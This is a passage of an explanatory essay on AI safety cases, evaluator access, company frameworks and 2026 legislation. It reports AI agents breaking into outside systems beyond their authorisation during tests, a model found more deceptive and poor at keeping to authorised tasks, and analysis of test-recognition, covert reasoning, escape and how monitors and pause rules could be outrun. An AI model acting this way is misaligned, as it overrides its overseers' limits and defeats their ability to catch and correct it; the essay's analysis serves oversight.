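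A company could publish a hash of the tested model, a short code computed from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor with access to the company's servers could later compute the hash of the released model and compare the two. The comparison would catch a swapped model, but it would also flag harmless changes, and the auditor would need separate checks on the filters and instructions around the model.

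Such checks require access to secrets on both sides. A company does not want to reveal its model's weights, and evaluators do not want to reveal their test questions, since the company could train the model on them. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of private models needs to protect both sides' privacy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure access for auditors, whom some laws will soon require developers to hire. The pilot involves AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. AVERI has defined four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access to information that companies do not publish.

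### Whether companies act on the findings

A good outside test doesn't improve safety if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines how companies responded to 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and judged 211 to be adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

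For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluators, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be well below 86%. But outsiders usually cannot tell from a company's public statements whether a reported weakness still exists.

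The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that just one case led to binding action. They contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have established powers, and conclude that AI evaluators need formal procedures for getting access, requiring a response and checking that the company has fixed the problem.

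## Whether a weak safety argument stops a company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets out when a model needs a safety argument and who judges the argument. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found serious problems with their most capable models, and their decisions give some idea of how much a weak safety argument can hold a company back.

### What the frameworks require

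Most frameworks start from a dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards cannot manage the risk. The table compares three companies, and its last row follows the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What triggers an argument | What it must show | Who reviews it | Who can say no |
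|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or OpenAI cannot rule out that it has | The remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error | An internal Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts where available | OpenAI's leaders and, for training runs, any one of several senior managers |
| Anthropic | A periodic Risk Report falls due, with special thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons | How large the risk is, both in total and given that rivals exist | An internal stress-testing team, and METR for some sections | Anthropic's leaders |
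| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | The company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level | A governance body inside the company | The same body, before a release |

OpenAI's top level for hacking, "Critical", is an example of a specific trigger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on tough targets when given only a general goal.

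Some of OpenAI's rules put the burden of proof on the company. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy new laws, OpenAI treats the best performance its testers have elicited from a model as the minimum the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Before a release, it must write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning.

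The weak point in OpenAI's rule for accepting risk is the word "acceptable". OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe harm, but the rule does not set a maximum probability for such an incident. Two reviewers who agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about the release.

The companies can also change the rules. OpenAI's older and broader policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised both of its special thresholds between its last two Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the latest one, Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a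 threshold. He would still prefer them to keep to their thresholds, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception.

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offers a way to judge such arrangements. In his definition, a company has control if somebody there can notice that something is badly wrong, object, halt the system and reverse course, and stands to lose something by not acting. To make this checkable, the company must give a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. McKee also asks who outside the company checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree. Under all three frameworks in the table, outsiders can criticise a decision but cannot block it.

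### OpenAI's rules for training runs

Most frameworks focus on release, but a model can do damage while it is still in training. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes them in detail.

Each safety case has to cover three layers of protection. The first is alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as intended. OpenAI's staff and its AI agents check the training data and repair exercises that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The second layer is containment, which requires OpenAI to secure the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the model runs) and the computers that host it, and to keep records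 of the model's actions that nobody can alter. The third is live monitoring that misses few known kinds of misbehaviour.

The safety case then goes through several people:

- Another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- Senior managers review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
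- During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.
- If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, get enough access to check the argument.

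The dissent directly addresses Leveson's worry that people who argue for safety overlook bad news. The veto also helps, because a manager with doubts can block a run without persuading the others. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a manager who repeatedly blocks important runs may lose their job. By McKee's test, the vetoes will deserve more trust once someone has used one.

The automatic pause depends less on courage, because the run stops if people do nothing. OpenAI had already adopted a similar rule in August. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. An AI could therefore continue for about an hour after being detected, which is short for a plot to corrupt next year's models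 but long for a cyberattack.

OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and expects them to change. It also admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. The managers will therefore be deciding on documents that OpenAI itself would not call full safety cases. A veto is most useful then, if the person holding it treats gaps in the argument as a reason to say no.

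### Anthropic's sixteen claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is the fullest example so far of a company arguing in public about the danger of its own models. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July and considers three threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out.

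By "misalignment" Anthropic means, roughly, something going on inside the model that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic makes eight main claims:

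1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or in other words to be good at misbehaving unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment.
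6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from undiscovered pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately built in is low.

There are sixteen claims, counting the four sub-claims under each of Claims 3 and 5. Anthropic uses "unlikely" in seven of them, "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in five, and "low" in three. The remaining claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and none of the sixteen contains the word "cannot".

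One alarming transcript does not refute a claim that something is unlikely, so a supporter of the survive-every-attack standard would find little to criticize in these claims. Their wording also accurately reflects the evidence. But "very unlikely" could mean 5% or 0.1%, so readers cannot compare the claims with Greenblatt's ceiling of 0.25% or any other numerical limit.

The claims fit together through a simple formula, which Mowshowitz accepts as true but doubts anyone can use. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

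risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Claim 3, for instance, concerns P for pervasive misalignment, and Claim 6 concerns U.

U has to describe a world in which the misalignment exists. If pervasive misalignment had gone undiscovered, Anthropic's tests would already have missed it, and there would be less reason to trust its other safeguards. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for this reason, though he notes that "somewhat likely" is a weak claim.

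Claim 3 has four sub-claims, which describe misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes that misalignment is "very unlikely", which makes sense if the four grounds are largely independent. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and each ground divides the odds of misalignment by four. Four independent grounds would divide them by 4⁴ = 256, leaving a probability of about 0.4%. If a single mistake could undermine all four, together they might lower the odds no more than one ground would, leaving a probability of 20%.

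One such mistake would be to underestimate how often models recognise tests. Anthropic thinks this only partly weakens its assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it matters much more if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model would have a reason to behave well in tests it recognised.

### Following the first claim

Claim 1, that the models probably cannot misbehave unnoticed, supports many of the others. Anthropic's evidence comes from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without showing it, leaving important thoughts out of their visible reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. If a model has to think through a plot in writing, a monitor that reads its reasoning has a good chance of catching the plot.

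Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. These capabilities could also appear suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. It adds that if Claim 1 is false, many of its other claims also fail.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but points out that a model good at hiding its abilities could hide them in these tests too. The argument also depends on someone reading the model's reasoning and on that reasoning being honest. A company that punished bad thoughts during training might teach its models to stop writing them down.

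The eight routes to disaster behind Claim 7 include sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and escaping from Anthropic's computers. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but incomplete. A company that prepares for eight named dangers learns little about how it would cope with a ninth, because it designed its defences for those eight.

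Anthropic concluded from these claims that the risk was "low". Its reasoning supported "very low", the rating it had given this risk in February, but it chose the higher rating because it was less certain than before. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards. The estimate rose over six months while Anthropic's models kept improving.

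Two disclosures make the claims about safeguards harder to accept. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security tests in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious.

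That last result is reassuring, but Anthropic looked for the first three only after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour in time, and Anthropic's claim that safeguards are likely to mitigate harm depends on noticing it.

The second disclosure involves the filters that are supposed to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. No red team could have discovered this by attacking the filters, because the problem was where Anthropic had switched them on.

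Anthropic published these facts about itself, and Mowshowitz came away thinking slightly better of the company. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased system that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic uses only for its own work. A safety process that began only at release would not have covered Model 2.

### What METR concluded

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this more on the limits of what the models could do than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

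METR was therefore relying mostly on an inability argument. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic will need better evidence to justify the same rating. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, could have asked for its own outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

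On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's published analysis under the new arrangement.

In November METR used wider access to examine a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had not declared that they had. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected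 from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is sensible, since publishing the evidence might have increased the risk METR was assessing. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Even with full access, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

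### When companies slowed down

Greenblatt predicted that even a 5% yearly chance of existential catastrophe would probably not make AI companies pause. Nobody has tested that prediction directly, because no company has admitted to a risk that high. But three decisions in 2026 show how companies behave when their safety arguments are weaker than they would like.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, later listed this among reasons to doubt the company. In his reply, Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including strong safeguards against biological weapons (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic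 Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic has far more influence over other companies' standards if it stays at the frontier.

This is a reasonable account of how influence works, but it makes a long pause almost impossible to justify. If the company can do good only by staying near the front of AI development, stopping would end its ability to do good, however weak its safety argument becomes.

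OpenAI, by contrast, paused training of models meant for release for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was also on hold, because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. OpenAI did not give a date for restarting or say what evidence would be enough.

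During the pause, some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while many other tasks waited for safer computing environments. The new monitoring may cost more than the two lost weeks. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, which over a year equals the cost of about ten weeks of that work.

OpenAI stopped after a break-in and some alarming test results, not because a reviewer had found a safety case inadequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. In effect, the company had relied on an unwritten inability argument. Writing it down might have prompted someone to ask what would happen if the estimate was wrong.

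Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from similar events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same week that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. So a safety argument did influence the decision, but as a reason to continue. METR later found that the safeguards deserved less credit than the models' limitations, which makes that reason look weaker.

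The third decision is the clearest case of a company accepting that a model was not good enough. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

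These cases count against the view that safety arguments never stop anything. OpenAI gave up a finished model and delayed its largest training run without proof that either would cause harm. But Greenblatt was mainly thinking of pauses lasting years, and OpenAI released another Astra model within weeks of the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. Axios wrote in August that "neither is stopping." Greenblatt's central forecast, that companies would go ahead without a high-assurance safety case, has held so far.

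Competition can also push a company to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused, and several senior safety staff had already gone. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce experts has to care what they think. Freedman also said that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

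That pressure has grown. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement did not prevent a record sale, and Anthropic now also has public shareholders who would lose money from a long pause.

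### A limit for every company

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The aim is to reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution by holding rivals to the same rule.

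The companies would need a common measure of how advanced a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores mean better prediction. The measure is exact, takes little compute, and is available before anyone has tested the model on dangerous tasks.

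Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could keep a model's text prediction just within the limit and then use rewards to train it to hack, plan or do research, which would make the model more dangerous without bringing it any closer to the next check.

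Kaplan's objection applies to the measure, which companies could replace with a better one. Deciding what happens when a model reaches a limit is harder. OpenAI has not set the first limit or said what evidence would pass the monitoring check. The proposal also leaves open who would review that evidence and who could order a company to pause.

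## Who must prove what under the law

Legislators can decide who reviews the evidence and who can order a company to stop, which OpenAI's proposal leaves open. They also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier example, a red team spent three weeks on a chatbot and got nothing dangerous out of it. Whether the company may release that chatbot depends largely on which rules apply.

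The table compares seven sets of rules. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House accord is a set of voluntary promises. The FRONTIER Act is the main AI safety bill before the US Congress, and Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. The last row covers a general rule of California law that the state is now using against OpenAI.

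| Rules | Who must show what, and to whom | When | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer justifies the risk to the EU's AI Office | By release | The developer's own limits, with a safety margin | Hold, but the developer decides |
| California, SB 53 | The developer tells the public how it assessed the risk | By release | Honesty, and keeping to its own framework | Release |
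| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with a state office overseeing it | By release, from 2027 | Much the same | Release |
| White House accord | The company shows an auditor and its own board that its controls work | No link to release | Each company's internal standards, due in January 2027 | Release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest developers satisfy licensed verifiers; the government must find a danger before it can stop a model | Continuing | An adequate framework; imminent catastrophic risk for a stop | Release |
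| Anthropic's draft (bill) | The government proves the danger to a federal court | Before or after release | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set size | Release |
| California public nuisance law | The state proves to a court that a company endangers the public | Usually after an incident | More likely than not | No order |

The European rules are the only ones under which a company is expected to hold back a model if it cannot justify the risk, and even there the company does not need an official's approval before release.

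### Europe: developers justify their own releases

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

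The Act does not specify how safe is safe enough. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, comes closer. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the developer has the burden of showing that it complies with the Act either way. A company that signs can rely on the Code to do this. A company that does not sign, as Meta chose in 2025, has to show the Commission some other way.

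Under the safety chapter, a company first sets its risk acceptance criteria. These are measurable tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and a statement of which tiers are unacceptable. It then adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that work worse than they did in tests, and similar errors. The company should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with that margin included. When it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a model report, which is close to a safety case and explains why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

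Suppose the company behind the chatbot decides that its model must not raise a novice's chance of completing a weapon plan above 5%, and it measures 3% in its tests. The chatbot passes if the company requires a margin of one percentage point but fails if it requires three. The company chooses both the limit and the margin, so if it wants to release the model, it can adjust either one to help it pass. The AI Office can object to either choice, but the company does not have to wait for the office's approval.

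The Code treats missing evidence as a reason for caution. Companies normally have to bring in outside evaluators, and a company that cannot find qualified ones should count their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If an in-house red team found no problems in three weeks, that would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than if outside evaluators had found none in the same time.

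If the Commission disagrees with a release, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. By then people are already using the model, and the Commission has to build the argument against it.

### California: publish the evidence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the transparency report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe what third parties contributed. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents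 to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

The company with the chatbot could comply with SB 53 by truthfully reporting that its red team had searched for three weeks and found nothing. It would not have to show that three weeks was enough. If the attorney general thought the chatbot was dangerous, he could use the law only if the company had misdescribed its work, left something out or broken its own framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the result as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. That description is generous, because a court can compare a company's conduct with its promises, but SB 53 sets no level of risk for judging the model.

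In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 53, the bill's successor, left out. The omissions include a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source AI.

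New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten law relies on disclosure, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

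The abandoned bans were less strict than they sound, because in both states the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. Inconclusive evidence would therefore usually have favoured the developer.

### How well disclosure works

The argument for SB 53 is that legislators do not yet know enough to write anything stricter. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the results, and public bodies check those disclosures. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier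 AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto.

After almost a year, checking is the weaker part of the law. The Carnegie report says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents. It says several basic questions are still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Few people can do this work. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

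Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It also questions whether a law based on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all. Disclosure helps if someone with power reads the evidence and acts on it, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release because the evidence is weak.

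Some companies now say they would accept more than disclosure. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory national requirements and says developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place" against misaligned behaviour. That would put the burden of proof on developers, including OpenAI. The company also endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate qualified independent assessors and one to regulate AI auditors. It had not previously endorsed some of them, and Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He does not specify how convincing the demonstration would have to be, or what should happen to a model if nobody can show that its safeguards are effective.

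### Promises in Washington and London

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company runs controls that monitor its models, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

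The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. Each company is due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House says each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

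The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. If a monitor is designed to catch 70% of break-in attempts and does, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, but somebody else has to decide whether 70% is enough.

The companies' promises could still have legal effects. California accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety, and a company that adopts a standard and soon ignores it gives prosecutors a specific broken promise to cite. That may tempt companies to adopt vague standards.

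An executive order that Trump signed in June also lets companies submit unreleased models to the US government for testing, but doesn't require them to. The testing can begin up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

Britain relies on voluntary testing too, despite its long history with safety cases. In 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Rough (2026) reports that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. It had taken new powers to regulate AI safety, mainly aimed at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but no statute requires developers to satisfy it before releasing a model.

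A House of Commons committee addressed the problem in November in *Guardrails for growth*, which covers independent verification, evidence before release and a proposed regulator. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. If ministers create a regulator, its effect on the burden of proof will depend on its powers. The chatbot would stay on sale while a regulator that can only request tests waited for the results, whereas a regulator that issues licences would keep it off the market until the developer provided them.

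### Two proposals for Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). Government-licensed organisations would check the largest developers, judging whether each company's framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this design because it avoids writing technical standards into law.

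A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could conclude that a company had followed its framework perfectly and that the framework was still not good enough. This is a harder test than any in SB 53, which lets a Californian official ask whether the company followed its framework.

Under the bill, the power to stop a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that these orders could also cover models that a company uses only internally.

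Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would make the government go to court first. It sets out a longer sequence:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and examine a company's models. The company may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they report it to the department within 72 hours.
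3. The department asks a federal court for an order and makes its own case that the model is dangerous.
4. The court decides whether to block the model.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

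In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why critics think almost no model would meet this test in time. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge who followed the draft literally would count the benefits lost to delay, as people who judge AI by its strengths want, but would not be told to count the benefits of caution.

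Much would also depend on how judges read "imminent". Safety cases are meant to address dangers such as a chatbot that slightly raises the odds of a biological attack at some point in the next five years. The government might prove such a danger beyond doubt and still lose because the judges did not consider it imminent.

Another weakness of Anthropic's draft is that it lets evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thinks its provisions on company security, escaped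 models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company later said its wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

It is reasonable to involve a court, because an official who can suspend a model without one could use that power to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. But if the government must win in court first, a dangerous model may stay in use during the case. An emergency order that takes effect at once and lapses unless a court confirms it within ten days would limit both risks.

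Neither proposal is law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Paying for harm afterwards

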